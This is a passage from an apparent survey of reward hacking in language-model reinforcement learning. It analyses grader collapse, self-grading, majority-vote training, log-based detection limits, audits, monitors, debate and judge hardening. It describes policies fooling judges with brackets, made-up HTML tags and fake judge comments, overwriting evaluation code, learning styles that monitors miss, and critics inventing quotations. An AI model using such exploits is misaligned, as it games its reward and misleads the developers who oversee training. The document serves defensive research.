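| Retrained on truthful labels | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

With the frozen reward model, the policy overshoots so far that its response is worthless. Retraining recovers half of the possible value and then stops helping, because the reward model now scores the policy's current response exactly right and more truthful labels of that response would not change it. But the reward model still predicts a higher score at a greater distance, when the true value would rise if the policy moved back. This reward model cannot correctly represent both the current response's score and how that score changes with distance.

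Gauthier and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, such a process settles on a response that is worse than ideal. In this example, though, the retrained grader is much better than the frozen one, so a disappointing final policy doesn't show that retraining has damaged the grader.

The paper's second experiment used a small neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units as the reward model. In each of 4,000 rounds, the policy took 15 training steps and the reward model received five new responses labelled with their exact true value. The reward model kept only the latest 50 responses, from the last ten rounds. The policy improved at first, then drifted away from the ideal response.

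The researchers then varied the reward model and its data, without giving the policy any foresight. Widening the hidden layers from 32 to 256 units largely removed the problem. Keeping every past response in the training data also largely removed it, and brought the policy close to the ideal. Keeping 500 responses instead of 50 did not reliably help. Forgetting may matter because a model no longer trained on its old labels can start to overrate a region it had learned to score low.

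These results undercut the paper's central claim that a lack of foresight causes the collapse, because the policy lacked foresight in the successful runs too. At most, a lack of foresight seems harmful when the reward model is too small or forgets too much.

### Does it help to anticipate the retraining?

Gauthier and colleagues propose adding the missing term back, which they call foresighted policy optimisation. In the simplest version, the policy maximises

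score − γs × (score − true value),

where γ sets the strength of the correction and s measures how sensitive the score is to the reward model's weights. If γs is 0.5, a response with a score of 5 and a true value of 1 gets a corrected reward of 3. An accurately scored response worth 4 still gets 4, so the policy now prefers it.

The corrected policy got close to the ideal response in both toy experiments. However, this version requires the true value, and rearranging the formula shows how much it relies on it:

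corrected reward = (1 − γs) × score + γs × true value.

The correction mixes the true value directly into the policy's reward. When γs equals 1, the reward model drops out and the policy trains on the true value alone. In the linear experiment, γs is 1.2 at the ideal response. We can learn little about foresight from success there, because the standard policy had to rely on the reward model's score.

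A second version, called lookahead, scores a response without needing its true value, by checking how the latest retraining changed the reward model's score for it. If the score fell, the response was probably overrated, and the policy should avoid it. In the language-model experiment, this guess had the right sign about 93% of the time.

That experiment trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct for 500 rounds, with one prompt per round:

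1. The policy wrote eight short responses.
2. The procedure selected the one with the highest reward-model score, after any correction.
3. A frozen copy of the original language model supplied a preference between that response and a reference response.
4. The reward model's final layer learned from this preference, and the policy learned to imitate the selected response.

Another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, then compared the trained policies' answers to the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a benchmark of truthfulness.

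| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction using the frozen model's preferences vs. standard training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead correction vs. standard training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| Correction using the frozen model's preferences vs. lookahead | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The evidence for the lookahead result is weak. Its p-value is 0.029 in a one-sided test, which would be about 0.057 in a two-sided test, and all the trained models come from a single random seed.

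The larger gain has other possible explanations. The frozen model scored a response by the probability it assigned to the words, which has little to do with whether the response was true. Using those scores to select responses may have kept the policy close to its original behaviour. In the published examples, this policy also declined to answer several questions, including one about how much of the brain people use. The judge had instructions to punish confident falsehoods but none about refusals.

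The comparisons also leave out the original model and a policy trained against a frozen reward model, so they don't establish that retraining harmed the language model. The clearest evidence of alignment collapse still comes from the toy experiments.

### A model that grades its own responses

When a single model is both policy and grader, every update to the policy changes the grader too. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Soft-SVeRL*, using prompts with several requirements, such as a length limit and a forbidden word. Another language model turned each prompt into a checklist. The policy wrote a response, then answered yes or no to each item, and more yeses meant a higher reward.

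The average reward is the sum of p(y) × r(y) over all responses, where p(y) is the probability of writing response y and r(y) is its reward. A small update changes this sum by

Σ [change in p(y)] × r(y) + Σ p(y) × [change in r(y)].

The first part is ordinary learning, in which the model writes more of the responses it rates highly. The second is a change in how it rates the responses it already writes. With a separate frozen grader, the second part is zero. With shared weights, the model can raise its measured reward by grading less strictly, and nothing in the reward distinguishes this from writing better responses.

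Dash and colleagues call the end point *always-yes collapse*. Once the model approves everything, the policy has nothing left to learn from. Shared blind spots make this more likely, because a model may overlook the same mistakes it tends to make.

IFEval is a benchmark that uses fixed rules to check whether responses follow instructions. In a run without safeguards, the model's IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% within 400 steps, while its measured reward rose. A grader that had collapsed into always answering yes would produce this pattern, but the IFEval score alone can't distinguish the effect of lenient grading from other damage to the model.

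The researchers then added three safeguards. First, they trained the model to grade examples with known labels. Second, they trained it to grade its own recent responses, using labels it produced by voting several times on each checklist item and leaving out items with close votes. Third, they penalised it for marking disputed items as satisfied in responses that had not passed the whole checklist.

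With known labels and the penalty, the score after 100 steps was 74.8%. Weakening the penalty raised it to 75.6%, adding the recent responses raised it to 76.3%, and increasing the votes per item from three to eight raised it to 77.0%. These are modest gains over the starting score of 73.9%. The runs were only a quarter as long as the one that fell to 55.1%, so they don't show that the safeguards would keep working in a longer run.

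Singh and colleagues describe two other ways joint training can fail, even with labels from real tests. In one, the *safe bet collapse*, the model gives every program a middling score. Suppose the model scores each program between 0 and 1, and the true label is 1 for a correct program and 0 for a wrong one. If the reward is one minus the distance between the score and the label, a score of 0.5 always gets a reward of 0.5. The researchers' remedy was to give no reward unless the score was within 0.2 of the label.

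They attribute the collapse to the low risk of a middling score. Average reward alone can't explain the collapse. If a program has probability p of being correct, a score of v earns pv + (1 − p)(1 − v) on average. This is highest at a score of 0 or 1 unless p is exactly one half, when every score earns the same. Under the new rule, a score of 0.5 earns nothing, so the model has to score a program above or below 0.5 to earn any reward.

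In the *empty solution loop*, a model that practises grading on pairs of wrong programs can make the task easier by writing programs that are obviously wrong. An empty program is the easiest to reject. The labels are all accurate, but the model influences which cases it has to grade. Singh and colleagues avoided the loop by using only pairs with at least one correct program.

### When a majority vote replaces the labels

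A policy can also grade itself without writing verdicts. In majority-vote training, it answers each problem many times, and every response that gives the most common answer earns a reward of 1. This doesn't require knowing the right answer, but the vote depends on the policy's responses, so the grader changes whenever the policy does.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, analysed this with the same reweighting formula that describes KL-penalised training against a fixed grader. If the most common answer has probability p, a full optimisation against the current vote changes it to

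p × e^(1/β) / [p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p],

where β is again the strength of the KL penalty. If e^(1/β) is 3, an answer that starts at 40% rises to 67%, then 86%, then 95%. It makes no difference whether the answer is right. Under the assumption that the same answer keeps winning the vote, He and colleagues proved that its probability approaches 1.

A small model was also trained on 25 maths problems, one at a time, using a related reward for confidence. The correctness of its preferred answer changed on only three. On the other 22, training just made the model more confident in the answer it already preferred.

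A policy trained on majority-vote rewards at first matched or beat one trained with real answers on three competition benchmarks, but then its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. Gupta and Joshi report that in one of He and colleagues' runs, the share of rewards that agreed with the true answers dropped from about 0.80 to 0.48 in about 260 steps. Even with the most stable settings that the researchers could find, training still collapsed at around 1,000 steps.

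Rewards from majority voting start out fairly accurate because wrong answers are scattered. Suppose a policy answers a problem 100 times. The most common answer is wrong and appears 15 times, the right answer appears 5 times, and the other 80 responses are all different wrong answers. The vote wrongly rewards 15 responses and wrongly rejects 5, so 80% of its rewards are correct even though it picked the wrong answer. If training raises the most common answer's share to 95 of 100 responses, at least 95% of the rewards are wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite a real case in which only 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were.

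The explanation so far covers errors on individual problems. In extreme cases, a model gives the same answer to every problem, and whether this happens seems to depend on the number of training problems. He et al. found that training on 128 or fewer problems was stable, while training on 512 or more consistently led to hacking. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains this as a competition between two processes.

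In Ding's model, each problem has two possible answers. The policy's preference on a problem depends on one weight specific to that problem and one shared by all problems. With N problems, each problem-specific weight gets 1/N of the training signal, while the shared weight gets signal from every problem. If half the problems push the shared weight toward one answer and half toward the other, their effects cancel out. But a small imbalance grows as long as most problems are still undecided. With more problems, the policy makes slower progress on each one, so the imbalance has more time to grow.

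With three responses per problem, the average push towards the leading answer is F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1), where p is that answer's probability. This peaks at F* = 0.096, when p is about 0.79. The critical number of problems is roughly

N = log(1/δ) / (λ² × log[F*/F]),

where δ is the size of the initial imbalance and λ is the strength of the shared weight. If δ is 0.01 and λ is 0.2, the limit is about 220 problems when the leading answer starts at 62%, and about 1,900 when it starts at 73%. If the leading answer starts above 79% on every problem, the model predicts no collapse at all.

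In a small transformer, Ding found that removing the shared direction prevented the collapse and restoring the direction brought it back, which is good evidence for the mechanism. The theory was much worse at forecasting individual runs. Its yes-or-no predictions of collapse were right no more often than predicting a collapse every time.

The result also fits the work on frozen graders, where exploits that succeed on many prompts spread most easily through shared weights. If a policy gives the same answer to every problem, its sampled answers always match, so the vote never penalises it.

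### Labels matter more than separate weights

Dash and colleagues used the same starting policy with several graders, so their experiments come close to separating the effects of bad labels from those of shared weights.

| Grader | IFEval score | Training steps |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 73.9% | 0 |
| The policy itself, without safeguards | 55.1% | 400 |
| The policy itself, with safeguards | 77.0% | 100 |
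| A separate copy of the starting policy | 73.8% | 200 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, a separate model | 82.4% | 200 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, a separate model | 84.0% | 200 |

When the grader was a separate copy of the policy, the policy neither collapsed nor improved. Separate weights seem to prevent the grader from drifting, but they don't add knowledge that the policy lacks. The comparison isn't exact, since the run without safeguards was twice as long. In Singh and colleagues' joint training, a model that shared all its weights with its grader still improved, because real test cases supplied the labels.

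The independent labels don't need to cover every problem. Gupta and Joshi describe a method that accepts a majority answer only after a formal proof that a computer can check. One policy trained this way averaged 35.40 over nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 for training with the real answers. In another study they cite, labeling 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose the problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random. This makes sense if the damage comes mainly from problems where the policy is confidently wrong.

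Updating the grader more often can't make up for a lack of independent labels. A reward based on the policy's majority vote changes with every policy update, and training still collapses. Gupta and Joshi report a similar pattern for rewards based on the model's own confidence. When a frozen model supplied the confidence score, the policy exploited it by about step 100. When the current policy supplied the score, training held up for 150 steps, but longer runs in other studies collapsed.

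If the labels are independent, the right retraining frequency depends on how fast the policy can change. Hacking can begin suddenly, as it did in Huang and colleagues' run, so if developers retrain the grader only every few hundred steps, most of the policy's answers could be using an exploit before the next labels arrive. The new grader would then reject those answers, but the policy might produce too few good answers for training to reinforce, which is another reason to restart the policy from the base model.

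## Can growing exploitation be detected and stopped during training?

Retraining a grader or restarting a policy helps only if developers notice an exploit in time. Data from the training run can't guarantee that they will. To find wrong answers that the grader accepts, developers need another way to tell which answers are right.

### What the training log can't reveal

Moya and colleagues proved this for a frozen accept/reject verifier that never rejects a correct response. They imagine a monitor that sees everything in the run, including every prompt, response, verdict, probability and gradient, but knows nothing else about which responses are correct. The proof compares two possible worlds:

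1. In world A, every response the verifier accepts is correct. In world B, some accepted responses are wrong. The verifier, the starting policy and all the random choices are the same in both.
2. The policy writes the same first responses in both worlds, and the verifier gives them the same verdicts, so the first update is also the same.
3. The updated policies are therefore identical, and the argument repeats at every later step. The two logs never differ.
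4. A monitor that reads only the log must react identically in both worlds. If it raises an alarm, the alarm is false in world A. If it stays silent, it misses the hacks in world B.

For a monitor that makes random choices, the chance of detecting the hacks equals the chance of a false alarm. Recording more data from the same run doesn't change this.

Knowing that some accepted responses are wrong doesn't reveal which ones. For any division of the accepted responses into correct ones and hacks, swapping the two labels leaves the log unchanged. A monitor using only the log therefore gives each response the same label before and after the swap, and that label is wrong in one of the two cases.

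The same swap limits attempts to control training. Suppose an automatic correction makes hacks less likely without making correct responses less likely. After the swap, it makes correct responses less likely but not hacks. So no method that uses only the log, including a KL penalty, can guarantee that it will reduce hacks without also reducing correct responses.

This result is less discouraging than it sounds, because the proof allows any labelling of the accepted responses, even one in which a curly bracket is the right answer to every maths problem. Anyone reading the log of Huang and colleagues' collapsed run would have known that a bracket was not the right answer. Warning signs such as a sudden jump in reward, thousands of identical answers or the self-internalization gap rely on similar assumptions about what good answers look like. They can work well on a particular task but aren't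 guaranteed to work on a new one.

### Correcting the policy with audits

Moya and colleagues supply the missing information by auditing, which means finding out whether an accepted response is really correct. One step of their method goes like this:

1. The policy writes responses, and the verifier accepts or rejects them.
2. The researchers audit a random fraction of the accepted responses.
3. They use the wrong ones to estimate h, the direction in which a change to the policy's weights raises the probability of hacks fastest. If they audit a quarter of the accepted responses, each wrong one counts four times, to make up for those they didn't check.
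4. They also estimate g, the direction that raises acceptance fastest, and remove the part of h that points along g.
5. The policy moves along g minus λ times what remains of h, where λ sets the strength of the correction.

Step 4 prevents the correction from slowing the growth of acceptance. Every accepted response is either correct or a hack, so if acceptance grows as fast as before, any probability the correction removes from hacks goes to correct responses.

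Suppose a policy has only two weights, with g = (2, 0), h = (1, 1) and λ = 3. The table shows how fast each probability would change.

| Update | Direction | Acceptance | Hacks | Correct responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier reward only | (2, 0) | +4 | +2 | +2 |
| Correction without step 4 | (−1, −3) | −2 | −4 | +2 |
| Correction with step 4 | (2, −3) | +4 | −1 | +5 |

In this example, the full correction makes hacks less common only if λ is above 2. The guarantee also assumes exact gradients, very small steps and audits that cover every kind of hack the policy produces.

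The researchers tested the method on the digit-replacement task, where ordinary GRPO had taught the model to copy mostly wrong hints and reduced its share of correct answers from 30.5% to 2.2%. With audits, acceptance again ended at about 99%, but nearly all the answers were correct:

| Accepted responses audited | Correct, with step 4 | Correct, without step 4 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 97.2% | 98.4% |
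| Half | 93.9% | 97.2% |
| A quarter | 95.2% | 96.1% |

These are averages over five runs. Auditing a quarter of the accepted responses took about 72 labels per run, compared with 293 for auditing all of them.

Step 4 made training faster but didn't improve the final result. After five of the 20 rounds, with full auditing, the policy got 85.0% of a small set of held-out problems right with step 4 and 65.6% without it. Without step 4, acceptance initially fell below its starting value in four of the five runs.

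The labels therefore seem to matter more than the geometry. If λ is 1 and we leave out step 4, the policy moves along g − h, which is exactly the direction that raises the probability of correct responses fastest. Audits used this way act as an occasional true reward. The experiment didn't include a policy trained on the audited labels alone, which would be a useful comparison.

A separate correction still works when the verifier accepts every response and leaves GRPO with no training signal, because an audit can distinguish the wrong responses from the right ones.

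The test was also easy for random audits, because hacks made up 56% of the accepted responses at the start. An audit of 100 accepted responses has a 95% chance of including a hack when only 3% of them are hacks. Random audits would have missed Huang and colleagues' much rarer bracket hack until it began to spread, but could then have caught it before it took over if someone had labelled the responses within a few iterations. A hundred responses is little more than 1% of the 8,192 that the policy wrote in each iteration.

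Detecting an exploit may take fewer labels than suppressing it. Egashira and colleagues, for instance, had to use an error-free checker on every second step to prevent the "python" collapse.

### Penalising what a monitor flags

Developers can also run a monitor that looks for signs of cheating and lowers the reward of any response it flags. The monitor doesn't have to be perfect, but the penalty has to be large enough.

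Suppose a hack earns a reward of 1. The monitor flags a fraction m of hacks and a fraction f of other responses, and each flag costs c. A hack then earns 1 − mc on average, while an honest attempt that fails earns −fc. Hacking is worse than failing honestly only if

c > 1/(m − f).

The penalty has to be above 1.25 if the monitor flags 90% of hacks and 10% of other responses, and above 2.5 if it flags 70% and 30%. A penalty of 1, which only cancels the reward, isn't enough. Even with the better monitor, a hack would earn 0.1 on average and an honest attempt would earn the policy's success rate minus 0.1, so hacking would still earn more reward on any problem the policy solves less than 20% of the time.

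Discarding flagged responses is a weaker remedy than penalising them. Hacks that the monitor misses still earn the full reward, and discarding the ones it catches does not make the policy less likely to write them.

The formula assumes that the monitor misses hacks at random. If it tends to miss hacks written in a certain style, the policy can learn that style, and m falls. The monitor is then in effect part of the grader, and it has its own triggers that the policy can exploit.

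Gupta and Joshi tested this approach during training on programming problems where the policy, Phi-4-mini, could overwrite the code that evaluated it. They found a direction in the policy's internal activations associated with taking shortcuts, then reduced the advantage of responses that scored high on it. The hacking rate fell from 99.9% to 24.9%, and the share of problems solved at the first attempt rose from 1.2% to 12.0%. Suppressing the same direction only after training, as the model generated answers, left the hacking rate at 72.3%. Intervening during training worked better but did not eliminate hacking, and the experiment covered only one exploit.

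Monitors that read a policy's output have trouble with subtle hacks. In another study in the survey, a language model checked records of coding agents' actions for hacks. Comparing ten records at a time raised its score from 0.45 to 0.63 out of 1, but it scored only 0.0 to 0.4 on "semantic" hacks, presumably those that show only in what the code does.

Recognising that a run has gone wrong may be easier than judging each response. Gupta and Joshi cite an auditing agent that flagged all six hacked runs in one experiment without seeing the judge. Developers might be able to use such an agent to decide when to stop a run, although it wouldn't provide a corrected reward.

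### Asking several graders

If a policy has to satisfy several graders at once, it can exploit only the errors they share. Researchers first tried this with reward models. In 2024, Coste and colleagues reported that ensembles of reward models help reduce over-optimisation, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that they "mitigate but do not eliminate" reward hacking. Moya and colleagues cite the second paper as evidence that better feedback can leave a grader's errors unresolved.

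More recent work on language-model judges suggests why. Gupta and Joshi report that nine frontier models carried about as much information as two independent votes, so seven of the nine added very little. If nine judges each wrongly accepted a fifth of wrong answers and their mistakes were independent, a majority vote would accept only about 2% of wrong answers. Two such judges who both had to agree would accept 4%.

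Some methods of combining judges' votes account for errors the judges share. One beat majority voting on most benchmarks and neutralised two known triggers, but in another study such methods closed at most 11% of the gap to truly independent voting. When the survey appeared, nobody had tested the methods from either study inside reinforcement learning. Training could make the problem worse, because it rewards the policy for exploiting any error that all the judges share, even one that is rare in ordinary answers.

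Different kinds of grader might share fewer errors than different language models do. For instance, a program that grades code by running it isn't affected by a confident explanation.

### Avoiding steep rewards

Gradient regularisation changes how the policy learns and needs no extra labels or graders. It assumes that exploits are often fragile. A wrong answer might get a high score only with one odd piece of formatting, for example, so a slightly different answer would score much lower. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, therefore trained policies to maximise

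average reward − γ × (length of the reward's gradient)²,

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient is long when a small change in the policy's weights would change the average reward a lot.

Their argument has three parts:

1. The penalty steers training towards flat optima, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the reward.
2. At a flat optimum, similar responses tend to get similar rewards.
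3. If similar responses also have similar true quality, a sharp difference between their rewards must be a grading error. A policy at a flat optimum encounters fewer such errors.

The proof assumes that responses vary continuously and follow a normal distribution around an average response, which isn't true of text. The third part is also doubtful in mathematics, where changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge both problems and rely on experiments to show that the method works for language models.

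In one experiment, they trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The judge was a 1.5-billion-parameter model that saw the true answer and scored each response from 1 to 5. The table gives the percentage of test problems the policy solved.

| Training | 0.5B policy | 1.5B policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| Judge, no penalty | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| Judge, KL penalty | 24.2 | 55.5 |
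| Judge, gradient penalty | 41.0 | 67.8 |
| Rule-based checker, no penalty | 52.1 | 72.9 |
| Rule-based checker, gradient penalty | 56.2 | 75.7 |

Without a penalty, the policies fooled the judge with extra brackets and made-up HTML tags. The gradient penalty closed most of the gap between the judge and the rule-based checker. Some of its benefit is probably unrelated to hacking, because it also added three or four points when the rule-based checker supplied the reward. That gain is far too small to explain how much the penalty helped the larger policy, although the larger policy's result seems to come from a single run.

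The method also adds little time to training. In the researchers' experiments on harder mathematics, it lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

A rise in the length of the gradient may be a warning sign of hacking. In an unpenalised run with the smaller policy, the length rose as hacking began. But the gradient can also be small during hacking. If a policy answers every problem with a bracket and the judge always accepts it, every response earns the same reward and the gradient is zero. Ackermann and colleagues warn that their penalty could favour such flat but wrong optima, though they didn't observe this. In a small simulation by Moya and colleagues, hacks became more common despite a gradient penalty. Such penalties therefore seem promising against fragile exploits, but an exploit that works everywhere may need another remedy.

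### Training a critic alongside the policy

In debate training, a critic tries to show the judge what is wrong with each answer. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this on competition-style mathematics. The policy was a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the frozen judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

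1. The policy writes a solution.
2. The same policy, with a different prompt, writes a short critique of it.
3. The judge reads both and decides whether the final answer is correct. It votes eight times.
4. The solution's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critique's reward is the remaining share.

The researchers used the right answers only to measure the results. They tracked the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, and treated a decline as evidence of hacking.

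When the policy trained without a critic, that correlation fell steadily. The policy's reward kept rising, but its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined. The share of its solutions that included comments written as if by the judge or the critic grew to about 90% by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

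With a critic, the judge stayed accurate for much longer. The policy's accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed close to that. Training on the true answers gave 77.3%, so debate recovered about 45% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the extra two points of accuracy, because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

Some of that stability could come from slower training. The debate runs used a learning rate four times smaller, and only about half of each batch trained the policy to write solutions. But when the researchers matched solvers and critics from different points in training, neither seemed to improve much after about 40% of the run. If both roles had finished learning by then, slower training can't be the only reason for the stability.

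Debate doesn't need labels because the critic draws on the policy's own ability to find mistakes. The proof about training logs doesn't rule out debate, because it assumes that the verifier's verdict on a response never changes, and a critique can change the verdict. But if the critic and the judge have the same blind spot, the critique won't help.

*When does debate help a weak judge?* studied debate without training and found that it helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Debate helped mostly by stopping judges from accepting wrong answers, an error that a policy can exploit. Most of the benefit came from the critic's first message.

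Training may make further rounds of critique and reply more useful. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than 50 words, hacking began sooner. A critique slowed the hacking, and letting the policy reply to the critique slowed it further. With this extra round, the policy became almost as accurate as one trained with the normal judge and a single critique.

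Critics can hack the judge too. Without a word limit, they wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. The researchers fixed this by penalising critiques above a limit of 50 to 150 words, but they think a critic will hack the judge unless something restrains it. A limit also leaves less room to explain a subtle mistake. Even with the limit, critics paired with the weakened judge often bluffed, for instance by inventing quotations from the solution. Telling the critic to confirm correct solutions did not change what it learned, because attacking them earned more reward.

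Other versions failed. A frozen critic worked no better than having no critic, which suggests that the critic has to learn along with the policy. Showing the judge two solutions to compare led to faster hacking. Kenton and colleagues report that in similar work by Wells and colleagues, the policy became more accurate, but the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections and hacking got worse.

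In the mathematics experiments, the judge also has something objective to check. Debate would be most valuable for tasks without an answer key, such as open-ended research, but on those tasks a judge may find it harder to tell a sound objection from a merely persuasive one.

### Does patching the grader converge?

The most direct response to a known exploit is to train the verifier to reject it. This works only until the policy finds another, so lasting success depends on whether exploits run out.

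*AdvJudge-Zero* provides some evidence that hardening a judge can reduce exploitation. An automatic search found short pieces of text that made a judge accept wrong answers, and the researchers fine-tuned the judge to reject those answers. Gupta and Joshi report that, across ten training runs, the average number of accepted errors per run fell from 655 to 42. The median fell less, from 168 to 40, because a few collapsed runs had inflated the original average. Hardening the judge eliminated all eight collapses seen across two datasets.

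A fresh search against the hardened judges still found text that they accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time. Earlier searches against ordinary judges had found text that worked more than 90% of the time in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. One round of patching therefore made exploits much less reliable but didn't remove them. It is unknown whether more rounds would. Researchers could test this by repeating the search and fine-tuning several times and measuring how often the best remaining exploit works after each round.

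A policy that can already solve most of the problems may not use an exploit that works 31% of the time, just as Egashira and colleagues' policies did not use a trigger that worked half the time. But if the exploit always works on the same third of the problems, the policy can learn to use it only on those problems.

Successive patches are more likely to converge on a reliable verifier if its errors can occur in only a few places. Zhang's programming tasks had a fixed number of test suites, and Gupta and Joshi report that repairing the 18 worst would remove about half of the reward that went to faulty programs. A language-model judge has no comparable set of places to repair, because a policy can write practically anything.

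Developers can narrow what the judge has to decide. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark in which AI agents carry out tasks with simulated phone apps. Its verifier checks every action that changes something against a reference solution. It requires exact matches for details such as ID numbers, so a message to the wrong person fails no matter how persuasive its text is. It uses a language model judge only for flexible text, with added "anti-hacking checks".

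On 450 human-labelled sequences of actions, 99% of those the verifier accepted were correct, compared with 53% of those accepted by a language-model judge alone. Froger and colleagues intend the verifier for reinforcement learning as well as evaluation, but its accuracy on a fixed set doesn't measure how well the anti-hacking checks would work on a policy that trains against them.

Other patches have also rarely been tested during reinforcement learning. Gupta and Joshi report that training a judge to reject cut-off responses reduced its acceptance of empty phrases to 0.1%, but they tested this only on fixed responses. Only seven of the 58 studies in the survey tested a defence against exploitable errors during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models.

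### What to measure

Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting a grader's false-positive and false-negative rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training, along with an oracle reward throughout. They also recommend reporting the variation between runs and the results for both the best and the final checkpoint, because reporting only the best can hide a later collapse.

The false-positive rate gets harder to measure as the policy improves. Estimating a rate of 30% to within about three percentage points takes roughly 1,000 wrong responses. If only a tenth of the policy's responses are wrong by the end of training, researchers need to label about 10,000 to find that many. The hacked share often takes fewer labels to measure, since only accepted responses need them.

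If the grader changes during training, researchers should score both early and late responses with each version of it, so that they can separate the effect of retraining the grader from the effect of changes in the policy.

The oracle should be as different from the training grader as possible, because a policy can exploit both while the training reward and the oracle reward rise together. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which policies trained against reasoning judges also learned to fool the more trusted judge, and reached an 89.6% win rate on a creative-writing benchmark.
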